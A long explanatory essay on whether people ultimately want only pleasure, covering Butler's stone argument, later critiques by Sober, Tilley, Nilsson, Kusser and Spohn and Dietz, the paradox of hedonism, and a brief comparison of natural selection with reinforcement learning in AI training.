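# Did natural selection make us want pleasure, or things in the world?

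## What is the dispute about wanting pleasure and wanting other things?

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain. It is a claim about what motivates people, not about how they should live. Philosophers have argued over this and related views since at least the second book of Plato's *Republic*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that nobody gives without intending some good to himself, and Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". David Hume, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, Adam Smith and Joseph Butler disagreed. Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, made the best-known objections in his sermons.

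Suppose a parent hears that their child has fallen through the ice on a lake. The parent feels dread at once and runs for the shore. An onlooker can't tell whether the parent wants the child safe or wants the dread to stop, because the parent would take the same path at the same speed in both cases. The parent may not know either. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the parent wants the child out of the water, and hedonists offer an account of why.

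Hedonists' account covers more than the word "pleasure" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts relief and tranquillity as pleasures, and dread, guilt and boredom as pains. So the parent on the shore is in pain in this sense, even without any physical pain.

### Ultimate and instrumental desires

The dispute is about what people "ultimately" want, and philosophers explain that word with a simple picture of how people reason their way to action. The parent wants the child out of the water and believes that a ladder laid flat on the ice would reach, and so comes to want the ladder. The parent also believes that the ladder is in the boathouse, and so comes to want to go there, and goes. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes this as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce another desire, which joins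 with another belief, until the agent wants to do something so simple that it requires no further desire. The desires that this process produces are instrumental, as the parent wants the ladder only as a means of getting the child out of the water.

Not every desire can depend on another, because the chain would then run in a circle or go back forever. Some desires must therefore be ultimate, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake. Hedonists and their opponents agree on all this, and they can agree about the ladder and the boathouse too. The hedonist only adds an earlier desire to the chain. On this view, the parent wants to stop feeling terrible, believes that the child's rescue will achieve this, and so wants the child out of the water.

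Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, gave the distinction a precise form in their book *Unto Others* (1998), which Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, quotes and criticises. A person S wants some thing M solely as a means to a further thing E when

- S wants M,
- S wants E, and
- S wants M only because S believes that getting M will help to get E.

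The hedonist claims that the parent meets all three conditions when M is the child's safety and E is the end of the dread. A person's desire for M is ultimate if they want no other thing E for which all three conditions hold.

The third condition matters most, because of the words "only" and "believes". Because of "only", a parent can know that relief will follow the rescue, and look forward to it, and still want the child safe for the child's own sake. To want the child's safety as a means to relief, the parent would have to want it for that reason alone. To show why "believes" matters, Brunero imagines a man, Barry, who wants his father to be healthy and gets a warm feeling from having that desire, but has no opinion about where the feeling comes from. Barry's desire brings him pleasure, but he doesn't hold it as a means to pleasure, because he has no belief connecting the two. A hedonist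 who wants to use cases like Barry's as support needs a theory that doesn't depend on such beliefs. The philosopher Justin Garson calls the belief-based theory inferential hedonism (we want other things because we believe they will bring pleasure) and the alternative reinforcement hedonism (our desires for other things last only because of their association with pleasure).

### Hedonism and its rivals

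Hedonism is the strictest form of psychological egoism, the claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own benefit. As Stich notes, egoism can allow ultimate desires for survival, wealth, power or prestige as well as for pleasure. A parent who dives in purely to be known as a hero, and wants that reputation for its own sake, would be a counterexample to hedonism but not to egoism. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on altruism lists Nietzsche among the egoists, but he had contempt for hedonists and wrote that man does not strive for pleasure, "only the Englishman does".

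Psychological altruism is the claim that people have at least some ultimate desires for someone else's well-being. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require people to be kind on the whole or any action to come from a pure motive. Sober and Wilson defend it as part of motivational pluralism, the view that people have ultimate desires both for pleasure and for other things, including the welfare of others. A pluralist can say that the parent at the lake wants the child to live and the dread to stop, each for its own sake.

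We classify a desire by how the person thinks of the thing they want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of John, who sees a man with his hair on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. John himself will benefit, but his desire is still about another person.

Sober and Wilson argue that someone who helps others for the glow it gives them is not an altruist. They compare this person to a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping people. The addict helps a great deal, but nobody would call him an altruist, and they say the same should hold if the euphoria comes from the helping itself. Brunero rejects the comparison because the addict acts on a belief about what helping will get him, while most people who feel good after helping have acted on no such belief. On the definition above, Brunero is right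 about people like Barry, but Sober and Wilson are right about anyone who helps *in order to* get the glow. The dispute is about how many people do that.

Since hedonism is a claim about all ultimate desires, a single exception makes it false. It would be enough for the parent to want, just once, that the child be safe, and not merely as a means to feeling better. The exception needn't be noble. Butler pointed to revenge, in which one person wants another to come to harm. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that a chimpanzees' tea party be held in the cathedral. The madman isn't after the fun of watching, and might provide in his will for the party to take place after his death. Such a desire would make hedonism and egoism false without supporting altruism, because it concerns nobody's welfare, so egoism and altruism, which can't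 both be true, could both be false.

A single counterexample would refute the universal claim that people want only pleasure, but it would not refute a weaker claim about what people mostly want. Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism", for example, holds that self-interest usually wins out and gives way mainly when little of it is at stake, which allows for many exceptions. Showing that hedonism is false would therefore not show how much of human motivation has to do with pleasure.

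The exception has proved hard to establish. According to a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that all motives are self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion said he had just refuted himself. Lincoln answered that the suffering of the old sow would have troubled him all day: "I did it to get peace of mind, don't you see?" Hedonists can give the same answer about the lake. They can also say that a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades does it for a half-second of pleasure at his own heroism. People often misjudge what will please them, as when someone steps under a shower that turns out to be scalding, but this doesn't refute hedonism, because the theory is about what people aim at.

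But being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it, as the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on hedonism argues. Hedonists sometimes reply that their theory is the simplest because it traces every action to one kind of motive. The entry answers that a theory tracing every action to a wish to survive, or to live with integrity, would be just as unified. The stories do show that neither watching the parent nor asking them will settle the matter. Sober and Wilson therefore turned from behaviour to its evolutionary causes, and argued that a parent who wants the child safe would care for it more reliably than one who wants to feel good.

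### Satisfaction and altruism, each in two senses

People still make one argument for egoism that needs no evidence. The argument is that everything I do on purpose comes from some desire of mine, and in acting I try to satisfy that desire, so I am always after my own satisfaction. Butler anticipated this argument in 1726. It confuses wanting the satisfaction of one's desire with wanting one's own satisfaction, a distinction Williams later drew. In the sense that matters for the theory of action, a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it, whereas satisfaction in the everyday sense is a feeling.

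Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied can each happen without the other. If a skater pulls the child out at ten past three, while the parent is still running and has heard nothing, the parent's desire that the child be safe is satisfied then, but the dread goes on. If someone on the path wrongly shouts that the child is out, the parent feels relief while the child is still in the water and the desire is unsatisfied. Williams's madman, if he puts the tea party in his will, arranges for a satisfaction that he will never feel. It is trivially true that people try to satisfy their own desires, but this doesn't show whether they do it for the sake of the feeling. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote in 1930 that although every impulse belongs to some self, it doesn't follow that the impulse is *for* that self's happiness.

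Biologists use "altruism" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines an organism's behaviour as altruistic when it raises the reproductive fitness of others, meaning their expected number of offspring, and lowers the organism's own. Stich prefers to measure inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, which also gives credit for helping close relatives to breed. On either measure, evolutionary altruism, as Sober and Wilson call it, depends on the effects of behaviour and requires no motive or mind, so Stich remarks that a plant could qualify.

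Psychological altruism depends on motive, regardless of the effect on fitness. Parental care is the clearest example. A parent who rescues a child from a frozen lake will normally have more descendants as a result, so the rescue is not altruistic in the biologist's sense. But it is altruistic in the psychologist's sense if the parent wanted the child's safety for its own sake. Much of the persuasiveness of the biologist Michael Ghiselin's line, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", comes from blurring the two senses. Evolution could have produced parents who love their children even if it had never produced a creature that gave up fitness for another. Parental care is therefore a good test case, because one can ask what motivates it without first settling whether evolutionary altruism exists, a question on which biologists are divided.

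### What selection and training act on

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ, pass on some of their differences through their genes, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. Suppose that some ancestral parents got their children out of danger promptly and others hesitated. More children of the prompt parents grew up, and they carried whatever genes had helped to make their parents prompt. Those genes had helped to build the parents' brains, and they spread because of what those brains made the parents do. Selection, as Brunero says, works only on the behaviour that organisms exhibit. If a desire for the child's safety and a dread that only rescue could relieve had led to the same rescues and been equally demanding on the body, they would have spread equally well. Biologists call whatever inside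 the organism causes the behaviour its proximate mechanism. The mechanism's evolutionary function is the effect that explains why it spread. Nothing in this process copies the function into the organism as something for it to want.

Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, is similar to natural selection, but the changes take place within one system instead of across a population. The system has a policy, its way of choosing an action from what it observes. In modern systems, the policy consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. The system acts, and a scoring procedure set up by the developers returns a number, the reward. An algorithm then shifts the policy's numbers slightly, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely and actions that led to low reward become less likely. This process repeats many times. The developers choose what to reward, but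 they don't write an aim into the policy, and the policy may not even observe the reward. Suppose a program earns reward for finding its way out of mazes where the exit is always a green door. A policy that heads for exits and a policy that heads for green doors will score the same, so the reward gives no basis for favoring either. *The persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, describes such assistants as "grown" through training, unlike ordinary software, which people program.

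Animals also learn from reward during their own lifetimes, an ability so old that even sea slugs have it. In 2019 work discussed in the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on altruism, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz point out that this kind of learning can produce new desires as well as new habits. A person could come to want a friend's happiness for its own sake because wanting it had led to reward in the past. Piccinini and Schulz see a taint of egoism in a desire with that history, but still count it as a form of altruism. We can't tell what the parent at the lake wants just from knowing that reward or selection shaped the parent, because many different motives could have produced the behaviour that selection or training favoured.

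## Does pleasure depend on wanting something other than pleasure?

Joseph Butler thought he could refute hedonism just by reflecting on pleasure, without evidence about how people behave or how they evolved. He argued that much of our pleasure comes from getting things we already wanted, so a person who wanted only pleasure would have very little to take pleasure in.

Butler made this argument in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), on the love of our neighbour. He first divides human motives into self-love and "particular affections". Self-love is a person's general desire for their own happiness. The particular affections include hunger, ambition, revenge and friendship, and each is a desire for some "external thing". He calls anything except the person's own enjoyment "external", so even a tired man's desire for sleep is a desire for something external.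 Self-love seeks such things only as a means to happiness, but the particular affections "rest in the external things themselves".

Butler then argues that nobody could enjoy one thing more than another without first having a stronger appetite for it. Without appetites, we would get no delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone". A hungry woman enjoys bread but not a stone because she wanted the bread. Sober calls this argument "Butler's stone".

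If this is right, self-love can't make anyone happy by itself. Butler says that wanting to be happy isn't happiness, just as wanting riches isn't being rich. Self-love can only lead a person to pursue the other things they want. Love of our neighbour is one of these other desires, and Butler sees no reason why satisfying it should bring less enjoyment than satisfying ambition.

Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, gives a careful reconstruction of the argument. With the conclusion about hedonism as a separate step, it runs:

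1. Some external things please us because we already wanted them and then got them, and they would not have pleased us otherwise.
2. So we sometimes want external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring.
3. So it is false that we ultimately want only pleasure.

Hume, in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, used the same argument and set out its order more clearly. Hunger comes first, and its end is eating. Eating is pleasant, and that pleasure can then become the object of a new desire, which Hume called "secondary and interested". A man may then go to dinner for the pleasure, but only because he was once simply hungry. Hume thought that fame, power and revenge work in the same way: "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise". He argued that if people can want an enemy's ruin without thinking of their own interest, they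 can also want a friend's happiness that way, and enjoy it when it comes.

The argument had a high reputation well into the twentieth century. C. D. Broad discussed it in 1930 and read Butler as trying to show that particular impulses can't be reduced to self-love. A. E. Duncan-Jones, who wrote a book on Butler's moral philosophy, called Butler's criticism of egoism "the classic refutation of it". Stewart (1992), in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, quotes this verdict to dispute it, and remarks that Hume borrowed the argument without crediting Butler.

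### Pleasures that nobody wanted beforehand

Some pleasures need no prior desire, although Butler writes as if they all do. Someone walking down a lane may catch the smell of violets and enjoy it without having wanted or even thought of it. Tilley's examples are a cool breeze and a colourful sunset.

This objection does little to weaken the argument, because the first premise above says only that *some* pleasures depend on a prior desire, and a single exception is enough to refute hedonism. Stewart adds that unexpected pleasures are irrelevant to a dispute about motivation. The walker did nothing to get the smell of violets, so the example doesn't show what the walker wanted.

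Pain is a more serious difficulty for Butler's argument. Hedonists say that people want to avoid pain as well as to get pleasure. In the preface he added to the second edition in 1729, Butler admits that without particular affections self-love would have nothing to pursue, "excepting only that of avoiding pain". A burn, for example, hurts whatever a person wants. J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century philosopher, asked why pleasure should need a prior desire if pain doesn't. Even if Butler has an answer, his argument covers only pleasure, which is half of what hedonists say people want. The other half, avoiding pain, includes escaping dread, which is what the parent at the frozen lake would be trying to do.

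### Sober's objection

Sober (1992) accepted Butler's premise for the sake of argument and attacked the inference. Butler's premises concern what people want, but hedonism is a theory of why they want it. Hedonists don't deny that a hungry woman wants bread. They say that she wants it because she wants pleasure and believes that bread will provide it. On their view, the causes run in this order:

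> desire for pleasure, and belief that eating will bring it → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's premise concerns only the last three items. The pleasure at the end wouldn't have come without the desire for food, and hedonists can agree with that. They are interested in the first item, the desire *for* pleasure. The pleasure of eating the bread can't have caused the woman to want the bread, because it hadn't happened yet, but she could already have wanted and expected that pleasure. In the same way, nobody can win a race without first entering it, yet people enter races because they want to win.

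So the second step of the argument can mean only that people want bread, which follows from the first premise but is compatible with hedonism. It can also mean that people want bread without first expecting pleasure from it, which would refute hedonism but doesn't follow from the premise. Reginald Jackson published a version in 1943 that has the same weakness. In this version, whatever pleases must be an object of affection, and something other than pleasure pleases, so something other than pleasure is an object of affection. The argument is valid, but hedonists can accept its conclusion, because people have an "affection" even for things they want only as a means.

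Stewart, writing in the same year as Sober, also concluded that the argument fails against any plausible form of hedonism. Stephen Darwall had conceded that the stone argument was inconclusive, but he pointed to other desires in Butler's first sermon, such as those for revenge and for the esteem of others, which don't seem to be about the person's own state of mind. Stewart answered that a hedonist can say we want the pleasure of *knowing* that others think well of us, or an end to our displeasure at an unpunished wrong. Hedonists can therefore explain these desires too, though, as before, that is no reason to believe that explanation.

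### Can the expectation come before the desire?

Sober's objection depends on people expecting pleasure from a thing before they desire it. If that were impossible, Butler's argument would succeed. Henry Home, Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and philosopher, argued for something close to this in 1751, and Tilley revived the argument. Kames says that a kind deed won't gratify anyone who has no wish to do it, so the prospect of being gratified must come from wanting to do the deed. The desire therefore comes before the prospect, and the prospect can't be the only motive.

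Tilley replies that a pleasure can depend on a desire even when the *expectation* of that pleasure doesn't. Suppose Ruth has never wanted to sing in a choir, and choirs please only people who want to be in them. Her sister, who shares her tastes, tells her that she would love it. Ruth now expects to enjoy being in a choir, and this makes her want to join one. By the first rehearsal she has the desire that the pleasure requires, but she expected the pleasure before she had that desire.

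Tilley then considers a stronger version of Kames's argument, which also fails. On this version, anyone can guess that a thing will be pleasant, but only someone who already wants it has *strong evidence* that it will be. If some of our expectations of pleasure were well supported from the moment they arose, at least some desires would have to come before them. But Ruth might have joined a band, a theatre group and a rowing club without much enthusiasm, and loved all three. She would then have strong evidence that she would love the choir, which resembles them. Her present lack of interest is hardly evidence against this, because people who expect to enjoy something usually come to want it.

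### Nilsson's defence of Butler

Nilsson (2013), in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism*, agrees that Butler didn't refute the usual form of hedonism, but thinks he refuted a cruder one, which Nilsson calls reductive hedonism. On this view, every desire *is* a desire for pleasure, so a man who says he wants a new watch really wants the pleasure of owning one, and doesn't want the watch even as a means. Some of Butler's words suggest that he had this view in mind, such as his complaint in the preface about "a strange affectation in many people of explaining away all particular affections".

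Tilley doubts that the argument refutes even this view. A reductive hedonist always reads "she wanted bread" as "she wanted the pleasure of bread". On that reading, the first premise means that bread pleased her because she wanted the pleasure of bread, which doesn't imply that she wanted anything but pleasure. Anyone who insists on the ordinary reading is assuming that reductive hedonism is false. But most people do read the premise that way, so Butler's argument may well stop them from becoming reductive hedonists. The philosopher H. M. Zellner found it hard to identify anyone who had clearly endorsed the view in print, so whether the argument refutes it matters little.

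Nilsson then uses Butler's point against ordinary hedonism. He distinguishes two benefits a person may get from someone else's happiness. Employees whose boss is happy may have an easier time at work, which Nilsson calls an external benefit. If they come to want the boss to be happy, they will also be pleased when this desire is satisfied, which is an internal benefit. Hedonists can easily explain why people want things that bring external benefits. But people also seem to want others to be happy even when they expect no external benefit from it. The only pleasure they could get is then the internal one, which doesn't exist until they have the desire, so it is harder to see how the prospect of that pleasure could have produced the desire.

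This argument is better than the original because it addresses where the desire came from, which was Sober's question. It isn't a proof, since Ruth was drawn to the choir by a pleasure that depended on a desire she didn't yet have. But Ruth's sister told her about that pleasure, and it is hard to believe that many parents came to care about their children because someone told them how satisfying it would be. A hedonist would do better to appeal to pain. Perhaps parents are built so that the thought of their child in danger is painful in itself, as a burn is, without any prior desire for the child's safety. They would then want the child safe as a means of ending the pain, and Butler's argument doesn't rule this out.

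### The inference that Butler's premise blocks

Tilley thinks the argument is valuable even though it doesn't refute hedonism, because it removes one of the main reasons to believe hedonism. People notice that they are usually pleased when they get what they want, and conclude that pleasure must have been what they wanted all along. They may draw the same conclusion from Abraham Lincoln's remark that he saved the piglets for his own peace of mind.

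In its crudest form the inference is plainly invalid, because the result of an action need not have been its aim. Tilley considers a more careful version, which he often meets in conversation:

1. Normally, when we satisfy a desire for an external thing, we get pleasure.
2. The best explanation is that we want only those external things from which we expect pleasure, because pleasure is all that we ultimately want, and that our expectations are usually right.
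3. So, probably, pleasure is all that we ultimately want.

If Butler's premise is true, this argument fails at its second step, though its form is respectable. If everyone leaving a shop is carrying bread, it is reasonable to think that they went in for bread. But on Butler's premise, getting something we want tends to please us *because* we want it, which would also explain why pleasure follows success. This explanation works equally well whatever the desire's origin. If Lincoln wanted the piglets safe, he would have had peace of mind once they were safe, whether he wanted this for their sake, the sow's or his own. His peace of mind is therefore no evidence of which it was.

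Tilley doesn't claim that every pleasure arises this way. Sometimes we seek a thing because we correctly expect to enjoy it, as when someone orders a favourite dish. He also doesn't try to prove Butler's premise, though he finds it plausible and says that many people, including many philosophers, accept it. Anyone who accepts it can't also treat the pleasure of success as evidence for hedonism.

### A circle in expected-utility reasoning

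Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, find a different use for Butler's point. They argue that it exposes a gap in decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. In decision theory, an agent's *utilities* are numbers that represent how much the agent wants various things. Some things have intrinsic utility because the agent wants them for their own sake. Other things get their utility from what they are likely to lead to. Suppose an agent is considering A, which may or may not lead to B. Write *u* for intrinsic utility, *U* for total utility and *P*(B | A) for the probability of B given A. Then

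*U*(A) = *u*(A) + *U*(B) × *P*(B | A) + *U*(not B) × *P*(not B | A).

The agent works backwards from results to actions, and picks the action with the highest total.

This works well when B is something in the outside world, such as being paid. How much a person wants a job may affect whether they take it, but it doesn't affect the wage once they have. Kusser and Spohn say the action "screens off" the desire, meaning the desire makes no further difference to the result once we know what the agent did.

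The agent's own satisfaction is different. Kusser and Spohn describe two men watching the same touchdown in the 1988 Super Bowl. One exults and the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman who was miserable to find herself pregnant two years ago is delighted to be pregnant now, because now she wants a baby. In both cases the desire affects the feeling directly, and not just through anything the person does. To calculate how much to want A, the agent must know how likely A is to satisfy, and to know that, the agent must already know how much they want A. If *x* is the total utility of A, the formula becomes

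*x* = *u*(A) + *U*(B) × *P*(B | A and *x*) + *U*(not B) × *P*(not B | A and *x*),

with *x* on both sides.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Ruth is choosing between an office job and carpentry, and she cares only about being happy at work. Happiness has a utility of 10 for her, and unhappiness has a utility of 0. The office job gives her a 50% chance of happiness however she feels about it, so its expected utility is 5. Carpentry makes people happy 80% of the time if they are keen on it, meaning they give it a utility of 5 or more, and 20% of the time if they aren't.

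| How much Ruth wants carpentry (*x*) | Chance that it makes her happy | What it is then worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 2 |
| 6 | 80% | 8 |
| 8 | 80% | 8 |

Only the first and last rows are consistent, because they are the only ones where Ruth wants carpentry exactly as much as it is worth to her. If she wants it at 2, she should take the office job, and if she wants it at 8, she should become a carpenter. Both are rational, and she can't choose between them just by wanting to be happy. She first needs some idea of how much she wants to be a carpenter, which is roughly what Butler said about self-love.

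Kusser and Spohn doubt that advising Ruth to adopt the higher value would work, even though it promises more happiness. People rarely know how much they would enjoy something if they wanted it more, and they can't take up a desire just by deciding to. Kusser and Spohn suggest that the equation describes how people revise their desires over time. Someone whose love of rock music has faded, for example, finds that the desire no longer fits the satisfaction it brings and has to look for something else to want.

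Kusser and Spohn can therefore accept both that people enjoy things because they want them and that people want things because they enjoy them. On their view, wanting something is a cause of enjoying it, and the enjoyment is a reason to keep wanting it, but doesn't explain how the person came to want it. This is close to what Garson calls reinforcement hedonism.

The circle arises for anyone who values some of their own states of mind for their own sake, not only for hedonists. It doesn't arise for every pleasure, though. A diner who tries an unfamiliar dish will usually like or dislike the taste regardless of how much she wanted it, so the ordinary calculation works for her. The circle counts against the idea that a hedonist could work out all their other desires by calculating which things would please them most, but it doesn't refute hedonism as a claim about human psychology. Ruth might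 care about nothing but her own happiness, hear carpentry praised, expect to love it and become keen for that reason. Her keenness would then help make the expectation true.

In the carpentry example, wanting the work made it more enjoyable, but Kusser and Spohn note that desire can also reduce enjoyment, as when someone pursues an aim so grimly that they can't enjoy reaching it. Suppose that carpentry makes keen people happy 20% of the time, because they fret over every joint, and makes other people happy 80% of the time. If Ruth's desire for it is 2, it is worth 8 to her, and if her desire is 8, it is worth 2. No level of desire matches what the work is then worth to her, though one would if the chance of happiness fell smoothly as her keenness rose. When the desire that spoils the enjoyment is the desire for pleasure itself, philosophers call the result the paradox of hedonism.

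## Does aiming at pleasure make it harder to get?

People who care about only one thing usually get more of it than people who care about many. A student who lives for her grades will probably get better ones than classmates with other interests. The paradox of hedonism is the claim that pleasure is an exception, and that wanting only pleasure, or thinking about it too much, leaves a person with less of it. In the same sermon as the argument about the stone, Butler wrote that if self-love "wholly engrosses us", there can be "absolutely no such thing at all as happiness".

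John Stuart Mill, in his *Autobiography*, described coming to a similar view after a breakdown. He had wanted to reform the world since his teens, and he counted on this aim to make him happy. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't be, and fell into a dejection that lasted for months. He still believed that happiness was the goal of life, but he now thought that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others or an art pursued for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote, "and you cease to be so." His breakdown is odd evidence for this view, since he had been aiming at reform, not pleasure, and was already in low spirits when he asked the question.

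Henry Sidgwick named the paradox in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) and stated a milder form of it, that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim". He had in mind active enjoyments such as games, business, study and art. Before a game, a player usually has no wish to win and just wants the excitement of playing. But to get much excitement he has to start wanting to win, and he never quite does if he keeps his mind on his own enjoyment. Sidgwick thought the effect was scarcely visible in the passive pleasures of the senses; a glutton, for example, can spend all day thinking about the pleasures of eating and still be hungry at dinner.

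The paradox covers three different claims:

- Attending to pleasure spoils it.
- People who choose whatever they expect to please them most choose badly.
- Someone who wanted nothing but pleasure would have nothing to take pleasure in.

A person could have one of these problems without the others. For example, a woman who loves music might keep asking herself whether she is enjoying a concert. She has a problem with attention, but she chose the right concert and wants plenty of things besides pleasure.

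### Attending to pleasure

Attention to pleasure might be a special problem for hedonists. Anyone who wants the greatest pleasures has to compare pleasures, and so has to observe them closely. Sidgwick took seriously the worry that this habit reduces a person's capacity to feel pleasure.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, trying to feel happier backfired in studies by two groups of psychologists. Schooler and colleagues (2003) played people a melody that was neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. They told some listeners to try to feel happier as they listened, and others only to listen. Mauss and colleagues (2011) ran similar experiments with a happy film clip.

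These results fit Mill's remark, but they concern how people felt during one melody or one film clip. The encyclopedia describes the paradox as the claim that people who try to get as much pleasure as possible end up with less over their lives. Someone who enjoys a melody less because they try too hard to enjoy it may still succeed in arranging a pleasant life.

The harm may come from checking whether one is happy enough rather than from wanting to be happy, although a listener told to cheer up will probably do both. The encyclopedia cites a 2021 article by the psychologists Zerwas and Ford for the view that monitoring one's own enjoyment can interfere with it. If monitoring is to blame, people could want happiness as much as they like and avoid the trouble by not checking very often. They would still have reason to think about happiness sometimes, since, as the encyclopedia points out, someone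 who wants peanuts would be foolish to go into the supermarket looking for toothpaste.

According to an old argument, logic alone also shows that attention must spoil pleasure. The argument is that a person seeking pleasure has to keep it in mind as an idea, and ideas aren't feelings, so what the person has in mind can't be pleasant. F. Arnold answered in 1906 that hedonists seek pleasant states, not the idea of them. We can learn only from experience whether keeping the idea in mind makes those states less pleasant.

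### Choosing badly

People can also lose pleasure by misjudging what will please them. Ben Eggleston points out that people tend to overestimate how much happier more money will make them, and underestimate how miserable a longer commute will make them. So someone who takes a better-paid job an hour further away to be happier may end up less happy. Daniel Haybron has collected evidence of a more general error. When people predict how an event will make them feel, they imagine the moment it happens and assume the feeling will last far longer than it does. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, calls this explanation the incompetence account of the paradox.

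However, bad predictions aren't enough to produce a paradox. If people can't tell what will please them, aiming at pleasure works poorly, but aiming at something else works better only if it happens to bring more pleasure.

In 1976 Michael Stocker suggested that love, friendship and community might be better aims. He thought they were among the greatest sources of pleasure, but that people who do everything for their own pleasure can't have them, because they never act for a friend's sake. According to a survey of psychological research that Dietz cites, researchers most often rank the number and strength of a person's relationships first among the conditions for happiness. Dietz leaves open whether hedonists can have friends.

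The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Stocker's explanation describes just another case of incompetence, because well-informed hedonists would see how much pleasure friendship brings and cultivate it for that reason. But even a hedonist who knows this would still want his friends' happiness only for what it brings him, and on Stocker's view that isn't friendship.

### Wanting nothing but pleasure

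Butler's own claim was about desire, and Dietz tries to turn it into a rigorous argument. He uses two premises:

- A person is pleased at a given time only if, and because, there is something that they then want for its own sake and believe to be the case.
- A rational person believes something only on evidence that it is true whether or not they come to believe it.

The premise about pleasure comes from a theory by the philosopher Chris Heathwood. The theory requires only that people believe they have got what they want, because false news can please people, as it may have pleased Al Gore when he briefly thought he had won the 2000 presidential election.

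Suppose Ruth, from the carpentry example, has never wanted anything but pleasure for its own sake, is perfectly rational, and understands her own psychology. She has not yet had any pleasure, and to get some she must believe she has something she wants. Pleasure is all she wants, so she must believe she is pleased now or will be later. But that belief would be true only if she held it or came to hold another like it. She has no independent evidence for it, so she can't rationally hold it.

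Ruth can't avoid this by looking forward to tomorrow's pleasure, because that pleasure will depend on a belief with the same defect, and she can't keep postponing the problem past the end of her life. It also doesn't help if she is happy today because she expects to be happy tomorrow, and happy tomorrow because she remembers being happy today. She would still be believing something that was true only because she believed it, so she never has any pleasure.

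Dietz compares Ruth to Miranda, a sick woman in a puzzle by the philosopher Peter Cave. Miranda has a placebo pill that will cure her only if she believes it will. Once she learns what the pill is, she has no reason to believe this, and she stays ill. Miranda could consistently believe in the pill and recover, just as Ruth could consistently believe she has pleasure and have it. Kusser and Spohn found the same kind of circle in Ruth's choice of job, where two very different levels of desire each justified themselves. Dietz's premise about belief explains why a rational person can't just move to the better of the two.

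Ruth could escape this problem if she also wanted to run for its own sake. She would start running, see that she was running, and be pleased. Becoming less selfish wouldn't be enough, though. Dietz imagines two people in love, each of whom wants only the other's pleasure. Each can be pleased only by believing that the other is pleased, and neither has any independent reason to believe it.

Some pleasures, like the smell of violets in a lane, come as a surprise, which is why Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case. Dietz's premise can still allow for these pleasures because it doesn't require a prior desire. A walker may begin to want the scent at the moment she smells it. But this makes it hard to believe that anyone has ever been in Ruth's position, because a single smell of violets would give her something else to want. And if pleasure is just a kind of feeling, as many philosophers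 think, the premise is false and Ruth can enjoy a warm bath like anyone else.

Dietz accepts that both premises are controversial. For readers who reject them, he suggests a weaker claim, that a *major* source of human pleasure is the belief that we have got things we wanted for their own sake. This is much easier to accept. It implies that people who want little besides pleasure would miss a good deal of it, rather than all of it.

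### Hedonism as a theory of welfare

Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, turns the paradox against a different kind of hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing that is good for a person in itself. People could want all sorts of things and this theory might still be true. Mill thought it was true, and he saw the paradox as a fact about how to become happy. Dietz argues that it is also a reason to doubt the theory. He assumes that his opponents think nothing matters except welfare, and then argues:

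1. Rational people who believe that something isn't worth wanting for its own sake don't want it for its own sake.
2. Hedonists about welfare believe that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake.
3. So rational people who accept the theory want only pleasure for its own sake.
4. Rational people who want only pleasure for its own sake get much less of it.
5. Other things equal, we should reject a theory of what is worth wanting if accepting it would keep rational people from getting it.
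6. So, other things equal, we should reject hedonism about welfare.

Dietz supports the first premise with the example of a medical student who says that surgery is the only desirable specialty but has her heart set on dermatology. We would find her confusing. He defends the fifth premise by saying that we want ethical theories to guide us, and that a theory which makes rational people worse at living well is probably wrong about what is valuable.

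The fifth premise is hard to accept, because a claim can be true even if believing it harms us. Dietz allows for this with the words "other things equal", so the paradox could count against hedonism only when the rival theories are about equally good. The fourth premise needs something like his argument about Ruth. If the paradox comes only from poor predictions or too much self-examination, the fault lies with people rather than with hedonism, which is the view in Eggleston and the encyclopedia.

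If the argument works, it also counts against some of hedonism's rivals. One rival theory is that only having their desires satisfied is good for people. Someone who accepted this and wanted *only* to have satisfied desires would have no other desire to satisfy. Another theory is that the good for people is a combination of having certain things, such as friends, and wanting them. Someone who wanted only this combination wouldn't want friends for their own sake, and so would never achieve it.

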